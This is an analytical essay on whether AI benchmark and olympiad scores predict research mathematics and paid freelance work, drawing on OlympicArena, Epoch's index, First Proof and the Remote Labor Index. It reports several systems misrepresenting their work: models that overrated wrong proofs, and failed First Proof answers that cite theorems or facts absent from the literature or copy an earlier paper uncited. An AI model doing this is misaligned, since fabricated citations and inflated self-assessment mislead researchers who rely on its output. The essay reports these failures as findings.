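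Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores correspond to outcomes outside the test. A physics benchmark would have it if the models with the highest scores were also the ones physicists found most useful in their research. Establishing it requires evidence from actual work, which no analysis of exam scores can replace.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well AI benchmark makers deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a small AI model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each, covering how it defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted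 the results.

Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Some practices were much rarer than one might expect:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

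Nearly half the definitions were contested, meaning that experts use the same word for different things. The percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a few misread papers wouldn't change the finding that most benchmark makers compare scores without checking whether the differences could be due to chance.

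Bean and colleagues also found that about 39% of benchmarks took at least some of their questions from whatever was easy to get. OlympicArena, which uses downloaded exam papers, fits this description. But these exams were designed for humans. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, the US contest. Students sit it without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. That makes sense for students, whose arithmetic isn't in question, but language models can be bad at calculating with large numbers, and a benchmark made of AIME problems wouldn't show this weakness.

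### OlympicArena's eight kinds of reasoning

Huang and colleagues claim to measure eight kinds of logical reasoning as well as performance in seven subjects. They gave GPT-4V each problem with its answer and, where available, its worked solution, and asked which kinds of reasoning a solver would need. People then checked the labels. GPT-4V could choose several kinds per problem, and the average problem has 2.73 labels.

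In the medal report by Huang and colleagues, the scores for each label look like this, as percentages:

| Kind of reasoning | What it involves | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | deriving conclusions from general principles | 42.3 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 27.2 |
| Inductive | generalising from specific cases | 32.3 | 31.9 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
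| Abductive | finding the likeliest explanation | 51.3 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| Analogical | applying a solution from a similar situation | 42.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| Cause-and-effect | linking causes to consequences | 46.7 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 34.1 |
| Critical thinking | questioning assumptions and weighing information | 48.0 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 33.1 |
| Decompositional | breaking a problem into parts | 33.8 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 21.4 |
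| Quantitative | working with quantities | 38.3 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 23.4 |

Models' scores on the different kinds of reasoning rise and fall together. GPT-4o and Claude differ by about 1.4 points on analogical reasoning and by less than half a point on every other kind, although they are five points apart in mathematics and three in biology. The subjects therefore distinguish these two models much better than the kinds of reasoning do. Even scores on abductive and decompositional reasoning, which sound like different skills, correlate at about 0.96 across all fifteen models in the report.

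Huang and colleagues still see a pattern in the small differences, describing GPT-4o as ahead in abductive reasoning and Claude as better at reasoning about causes. But the abductive scores are consistent with GPT-4o having solved two more problems than Claude in a set of 550, and a difference that small is most likely due to chance.

Scores like these would be nearly parallel whether or not models have eight separate abilities. One reason is that the labels overlap, so solving a problem with three labels raises three scores. The labels probably also depend on the subject. If GPT-4V mostly gave the abductive label to biology problems and the decompositional label to mathematics problems, the abductive score would be higher simply because models do better on the biology problems. Checking the labels by hand doesn't solve this, because the scores would still reflect the difficulty of the problems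 even if every label were reasonable.

A change to a model that raised one score and lowered another would be much better evidence of separate abilities. Li and colleagues found that one stage of their training cut SU-01's score on final answers from 69.2% to 59.8%, while its score on basic proofs rose from 33.8% to 57.6%. Nobody has shown anything similar for OlympicArena's eight labels.

### The case for one general ability

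People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explains this. AI models show the same pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56 for 29 models and 0.73 for 591 models. Kearns found an average of 0.64 for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles.

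Researchers analyse such correlations with a latent factor model, which treats each test score as the result of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus some error:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ is the list of its hidden abilities, and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to each test, such as confusing instructions. $L$ is a table of numbers, called loadings, that show how strongly each ability affects each score. Researchers observe only $x$ and estimate the rest from many models at once. Suppose there is one ability, all variables are on a standard scale, and two tests each have a loading of 0.8. Then the tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which happens to be the average that Kearns found. In the study of 591 models, one factor, which the study calls "artificial general ability", affected every test and accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores.

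If models have a general ability that affects their performance across fields, a model that did unusually well in olympiad physics would probably also be better at law or translation. A broad test with hard questions would then be a reasonable way to follow AI progress.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined scores from 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but the tests overlap. If models A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, B's two scores indicate which benchmark is harder, and A and C become comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, relates the method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

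$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row of this table applies the formula to a recent model:

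| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI separates models well between 140 and 150 but can't rank the best current models, while WeirdML still can. A model gets an index value only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, where tests are informative. Each estimate has a range of plausible values, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes these ranges as better justified than those from the earlier method.

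In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

The index can't show that a general ability exists, because its formula assumes one. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that developers can optimise for the benchmarks it uses, and that a very capable specialist model may get a low score. It also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Fable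 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra therefore did as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general index of 170. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the six-point gap between its two fields can be the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. A single number summarises these models well, but it leaves out differences that matter to anyone who wants to use one for a particular job.

### Whether the general factor is model size

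Kearns suspects that researchers have mistaken the effect of size for general ability in AI models. Larger models do better on most tests, so a single factor behind the scores may largely reflect the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed go together among children aged five to fifteen because both improve with age. A statistician who didn't know the children's ages might find a single factor behind the two and call it general ability.

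In Kearns's data, an ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Size alone could account for about 47% of the differences between models in this factor. Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model, in which size affects several abilities and the abilities affect the scores:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad x = Lf + e$$

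Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ is how strongly size affects each ability, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for differences between models of the same size. Kearns also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, much as Epoch AI does, because a straight line fits percentages poorly near the bottom and top of the scale. Three main factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One affected simple tasks such as counting objects, another tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the smallest tasks where a model has to keep track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size.

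His own comparison makes this conclusion doubtful. He also fitted the rescaled scores without any information about size, and the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The three abilities can also correlate, and all of them increase with size, so a more general ability could still lie behind them.

The correlations between tasks are more direct evidence. When Kearns adjusted the scores for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the pattern, but models that do well on one task for their size still tend to do well on others. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount or quality of training data, which the number of parameters doesn't capture. That would explain where a general ability comes from without showing that there isn't one.

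Kearns also tested how well his statistical model predicts scores on tasks it hasn't seen. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of the AI models to work out how those abilities relate to the missing task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. His statistical model did better than the main alternative on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task about working out when someone was free.

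In the same test, predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56. Using a model's results on the other 18 tasks reduced that error by about two-thirds, which suggests that the general factor is more than a stand-in for size. This is fairly good evidence that scores carry some general information about a model. However, it comes from multiple-choice puzzles and from openly available models, few of which were trained mainly to win one kind of contest.

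### Training for contests

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared two students. The first practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks AI models are like the first, but more extreme. If he is right, past correlations could be a poor guide to what a contest score means once developers aim to do well in contests.

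The SU-01 project is a useful case because Li and colleagues describe their training in detail. They started with P1-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that was already good at mathematics and physics, and trained it in two stages:

1. *Fine-tuning.* The model learned to imitate 338,000 pieces of reasoning written by a stronger model. Many were solutions to olympiad problems, along with checks and corrections of those solutions, but the set also included general science, programming and ordinary chat.
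2. *Reinforcement learning.* The model attempted problems and received a reward for success. At first, the reward depended only on the final answer to 8,967 checkable problems. Later, another AI model judged the full argument in mathematics, and the team added proof problems, asked the model to repair its failed attempts, and had it learn again from rare successes.

In the first part of the reinforcement learning, the model made a group of attempts at each problem. The training signal for each attempt was its reward, 1 or 0, minus the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts were right, the average was 0.25, so each correct attempt got a signal of 0.75, which made it more likely, and each wrong one got -0.25, which made it less likely. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, the signal was zero and the model learned nothing from that problem, so the team removed problems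 that were too easy or too hard.

When it took an exam, SU-01 could also check and revise its work repeatedly. With this procedure it scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the cutoff for gold, compared with 21 without it. These are its results without the procedure on some other tests:

| Test | Starting model | SU-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, final answers | 69.3% | 77.5% |
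| Mathematics, proofs | 20.0% | 57.6% |
| FrontierScience olympiad questions, physics | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| FrontierScience olympiad questions, chemistry | 57.5% | 69.4% |
| FrontierScience olympiad questions, biology | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| FrontierScience research tasks | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics and physics, so Li and colleagues see the chemistry and research scores as evidence that the training improved scientific reasoning in general. This supports a common reply to Sutskever that practice on checkable problems teaches habits useful elsewhere, such as noticing a mistake or trying another approach.

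The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The research scores are consistent with 60 tasks, of which the starting model solved two and SU-01 solved seven. Of the five extra successes, two were in physics, three in biology and none in chemistry. The biology olympiad scores are consistent with ten questions that each model attempted four times, so the apparent decline is one answer out of 40. Chemistry is the most convincing case, with about 19 more correct answers out of 160. But the fine-tuning included general science questions, so the gain may have come from training on science rather than on mathematics. Chemistry scores from just before and just after the reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations.

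There is better evidence that contest skills carry over within mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google has built a research agent, Aletheia, on Gemini Deep Think, the line of models that reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad, and has used it on research-level problems. Sutskever's drilled student would presumably struggle with such problems. But research mathematics is close to olympiad mathematics, so this example is weak evidence on whether contest training helps with work that has no clear right answer.

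### Why a medal may mean less for a model

A medal is informative about a student because there is a limit to how much anyone can practise. Suppose that a contest score is the sum of general ability $g$ and preparation $p$, which are independent and vary among contestants along a bell curve. For someone who scores $d$ points above average, the best estimate of how far their general ability is above average is

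$$d \times \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of ability and preparation, which measure how widely each varies. If both vary equally, a score 20 points above average suggests 10 points of extra ability. If preparation varies three times as widely, the same score suggests only 2 points.

Preparation can vary far more among models than among students. Moshkov and colleagues, a team at Nvidia, trained one version of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 414,890 examples of writing, checking and correcting proofs. A student who studied ten of these a day would need more than a century. Another developer might include hardly any contest problems, and a reader who sees only the two models' scores can't tell how much of the gap comes from practice. (Special training isn't always decisive. On 30 development problems worth 210 points,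 the ordinary Nemotron model scored 162 when it could search at length for proofs, and the better of the two specialised versions scored 180.)

A student's medal is also evidence of more basic abilities. Anyone who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly count the objects in a picture, remember what happened yesterday and recognise the same question in different words, so examiners have no reason to test these things. Models can fail at them. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or rephrasing it, shifted models' scores considerably. Bean and colleagues recommend including several versions of a question for this reason.

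Parallel attempts also change which abilities a score reflects. Nvidia's system officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. For each problem, three versions of the model each wrote 16 proofs for each of eight sets of instructions, producing 384 proofs in the first round. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable. If none passed, it revised the most promising ones in batches of up to 192 new attempts. It generated about 2.3 billion tokens during the contest. A student who scores 30 points has time to explore only a few approaches to each problem, so the student's score depends much more on choosing a good approach early.

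The search also showed that the system overrated some of its own proofs, a weakness the contest doesn't measure. By the end of the contest, its own judgements, converted into points, added up to about 32, two more than the official markers gave. The difference came from problems 3 and 6, where its judges gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned only one point each. Models from three other companies also overrated these proofs when they graded them afterwards. The contest doesn't penalise complete confidence in a wrong proof, but a scientist who relied on that proof could lose months.

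## Whether contest scores predict research and paid work

It was hard to test whether contest scores predict success at other work while even the best models failed at nearly all of it, including proving new theorems and finishing jobs for clients. Since the olympiad gold scores of 2025, models have succeeded at a good deal of this work, especially in mathematics, so contest scores can now be compared with results outside contests.

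### Olympiad questions and research tasks in FrontierScience

FrontierScience lets researchers compare the same models on olympiad questions and on research tasks. For the research tasks, Wang and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, and asked them to write problems like those that come up during a research project. Each task should take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours. The scientists wrote over 200 tasks, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. The team released 60 of them, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology.

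One physics task involves a magnetized plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along the magnetic field and across it. The solver has to derive how the frequency of certain waves depends on their wavelength, and then recover the known formula for a cold plasma. The calculation is long, but the task is more like a very hard exam question than a research project, because the scientist who wrote it had already decided which waves to study, which terms to keep and what to check the result against.

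The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives scores on both sets for these models, which date from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Olympiad questions | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

GPT-5.2's olympiad and research scores are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder research is. An olympiad answer is marked right or wrong, while a research answer passes if it earns at least seven of ten rubric points. If a model had an independent 55% chance of earning each of ten one-point items, it would pass about 27% of the research tasks. With a pass mark of five, the same answers would pass about 74% of the time.

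The adversarial filtering also differed, because the writers judged a model's attempt at a research task by its rubric score instead of by whether the answer was right. Nobody has measured how well people do on either set. A score of 25% on the research tasks would be impressive if specialists from a neighbouring field passed 10% of them, but poor if they passed 90%.

Comparing models within each set avoids these problems. The four models in the table rank in the same order on both sets, as expected if olympiad scores predicted research scores. But GPT-5, which scored lower than GPT-5.2 on the olympiad questions, tied with it at 25% on the research tasks, while the newer GPT-5.1 scored only about 19%. With 60 tasks, a six-point gap is fewer than four tasks, so a different selection could easily change the order of the top models. The only large difference is between GPT-4o and the others,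 which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That training seems to have helped with both kinds of question.

### Ten unpublished research problems

A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test models on problems from research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round with formal grading, held in May and June 2026. The round used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but had not yet published, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls one or more models many times and checks their work.

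Thirty specialists then reviewed the 39 answers much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, gave passing answers to six problems. It produced nothing on a seventh because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service, but the organisers think it would plausibly have solved that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, each gave five passing answers. A Princeton harness, which had technical faults during the run, gave one.

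The contributors had recorded beforehand how long their own solutions took. For five of the problems, the comparison looks like this:

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Random differential equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
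| Lattice theory | four to five months | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent about $11 solving the lattice problem, which had come out of months of serious effort by two mathematicians. None of the systems made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken its author the equivalent of a few full days. The time a problem took humans was therefore a poor guide to whether the models could solve it. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature. Contests barely test this kind of difficulty, because their problems stay within a syllabus that contestants have studied.

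Some of the successes also relied on strengths that contests barely reward. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that one AI solution used a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Olympiad problems usually have a fairly short solution, because students must find and write it in a few hours. ProofCouncil's answer on random differential equations was more original. It used a different method from the one used by the problem's authors and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

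The failed answers typically had meticulous routine steps, but the hardest step was missing or vague. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about matroids, which generalize the idea of independent vectors, ProofCouncil cited the literature for a key fact that the literature doesn't contain. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

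Other failed answers were closer to correct. ProofCouncil had the right approach to a problem about operator algebras, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the answer. This gap between the right approach and a correct answer is hard to see in a contest score because Olympiad proofs are short and mostly self-contained. A model has little opportunity to cite a result in place of a missing step, and a grader doesn't need days to find out whether a step can be filled in.

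Even correct answers could be unacceptable as research papers. One problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had already answered, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil copied parts of the earlier paper almost line by line, including the diagram labels, without citing it. The referees noted that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human author immediately, but the grading rules let a correct proof pass however bad its citations were.

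First Proof (2026) ran another round in October, with ten new problems whose known proofs were up to 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra, with no harness, solved seven for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

The October round also included a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. The system cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Yet in July, an investor who tested several models on the 2026 mathematics olympiad had reported a perfect score for one from Moonshot AI. If that model was Kimi K3 or something similar, and the answers were marked correctly, a model can get full marks at the olympiad and still fail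 all ten research problems.

The programming olympiad would have been a better predictor. Kimi K3 scored 49% on Vals AI's version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A contest on which two models still score differently can help predict their research performance, even in another subject.

### From gold medals to open problems

At least one mathematician already knew a solution to each First Proof problem. In 2026, models also began to solve famous unsolved problems. Models had improved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 models were solving extremely hard problems meant only for top experts. The olympiad golds came between those dates, in July 2025.

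The first big result was about a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives almost $2n$. A finer grid does better still. Since

$$65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2,$$

a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt{65}$ has 16 points at distance exactly 1 from any point that isn't near the edge. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid of this kind has about $8n$ pairs. Numbers that are a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs per point, and the count per point can grow without limit as $n$ increases, but extremely slowly.

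Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than this. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, every sufficiently large set of $n$ points should have fewer than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit pairs. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), the model's proof gives ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit pairs for one fixed $\varepsilon$. That $\varepsilon$ is very small, but $n^{\varepsilon}$ eventually outgrows the gain from any grid. One researcher ran the model, two others checked the proof, and nine outside mathematicians then verified it and wrote a clearer version.

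When a contest problem asks for a proof or an example, the solver knows that one exists. But the usual belief about the unit distance problem had been wrong for 80 years, so a solver who trusted the experts would have spent the time looking for a proof that doesn't exist. The solution also needed tools from far outside plane geometry. The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption* traces them to algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers.

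Still, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. Several other mathematicians consider a counterexample less valuable than a proof that Erdős was right, because a proof would probably have needed ideas that are useful elsewhere. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt nevertheless called the counterexample the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself, and not only as a sign of what might come.

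In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with finding it. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The polynomial map $(x, y) \mapsto (x - y^2, y)$ undoes this one. The original map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge's counterexample is a map in three dimensions, and it also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

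Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Many olympiad problems also have answers that are easy to check, but contestants, unlike people working on an open conjecture, know that the organisers have already found an answer.

Proofs of two more famous conjectures followed in November. The first was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. It implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026), a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic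 model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The second was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which AI helped to prove. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be.

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes a less complete success. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A rule combines solutions in fractions to make new ones, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to produce infinitely many others. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But they extended a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and the AI did not provide the idea needed to settle whether ranks have an upper limit,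 which is still an open question.

### How often models solve open problems

A list of famous successes shows what models can do at their best, but not how often they fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". It is also often unclear how much a company spent or how much its mathematicians helped. Three projects have published the number of problems that their models attempted:

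| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statements of open Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Major open problems across mathematics | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

The first two rows come from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), which used an AI agent that wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. The figure of nine is slightly high, since Adamczewski and Bloom point out that some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem. They count four problems that the agent clearly resolved.

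The third row gives GPT-6 Astra's result on Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, selected ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. All were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The other four models solved none. Lean makes the grading reliable but the test harder, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising the standard results it relies on.

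The last row is from OpenAI, which released results on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) examined them a few days later. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model's success was not limited to counterexamples like the one it found for unit distances. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. By the time of the analysis, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

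The shares aren't comparable, because the problems differ so much in difficulty, and they quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release. A success rate of a few percent would be very poor at an olympiad, but it is remarkable here because mathematicians had failed on all of these problems. A lab that can try thousands of them also needs to solve only a small share to succeed.

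Mathematicians' own work provides other evidence. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick, used in Sauer's paper with Sabine Braun, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures depend on what authors choose to disclose, but a sixfold rise in four months is hard to explain unless many of them had begun to find the models useful.

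### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on work that is much less like a contest. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game design, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. People then compare the result with what the professional delivered, and count the project as a success only if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

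This standard is closer than any answer key to how work is judged in a job. A request for an animated advertisement has no single right answer, and a delivery that is nine-tenths finished counts as a failure. But the projects are self-contained, and the index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team, which is a large part of most jobs.

In October 2025, three months after the gold-level scores at the mathematics olympiad, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The olympiad scores were a very poor guide to whether AI could do skilled remote work at that point.

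Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra had a record score on Epoch AI's mathematics index and beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the programming olympiad, but it completed only half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is about two months newer, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a client who had chosen between the two companies' models by their contest scores would probably have picked the one that completed fewer projects.

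### What the order of events can show

In mathematics, AI models succeeded in contests before they succeeded in research, with about ten months between the olympiad golds and the unit distance result. This order does not show that skill at contest problems led to skill at research, because it could appear even if neither affected the other. Developers were making models larger and giving them more reinforcement learning, which could have improved both skills, and success would have come first at the easier task.

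For example, the formula behind Epoch AI's capabilities index can be applied to two imaginary tests, a contest with a difficulty of 140 and a research test with a difficulty of 155. Both have a slope of 0.2.

| Capability | Contest score | Research score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |
| 170 | almost 100% | 95% |

In this example, the contest score rises first, even though doing well in contests contributes nothing to research. Both scores rise with capability. The order of events in mathematics is therefore very weak evidence that training on contest problems produced the research results.

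Contest scores can still predict research scores when a common cause drives both. Someone who knew the two curves could have used the contest score's rise from 50% to 88% to forecast correctly that research scores would start to climb. The prediction stops working in two situations. One is saturation, as in the last two rows, where the contest score barely rises while the research score goes up by 22 points.

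Contest scores can also rise without any improvement in research performance if a developer trains a model for the contest without raising its general capability. The SU-01 project tests this only partly, because its contest training also included general science questions. After that training, its model did slightly better on FrontierScience's research tasks.

To separate the effect of contest skill from that of a common cause, researchers would need to compare models of the same age and size that differ mainly in the amount of contest training, and see whether those with more of it do better research. Comparing models released in different years can't separate the two, because almost everything about the models improved at the same time.

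There are also signs that a single number for capability is too simple. If the same capability lay behind both contests and freelance work, GPT-6 Astra should not have lagged so far behind. Results also vary within research. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), which covers different kinds of research assistance, GPT-5.5 led in data analysis and in writing and running code, while Claude Opus 4.7 led in carrying a project through from start to finish. (A Claude model judged that last category, which may have helped Opus.) Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor by 10.2 points in that category but by only 2.7 overall, so some research skills improved much faster than others.

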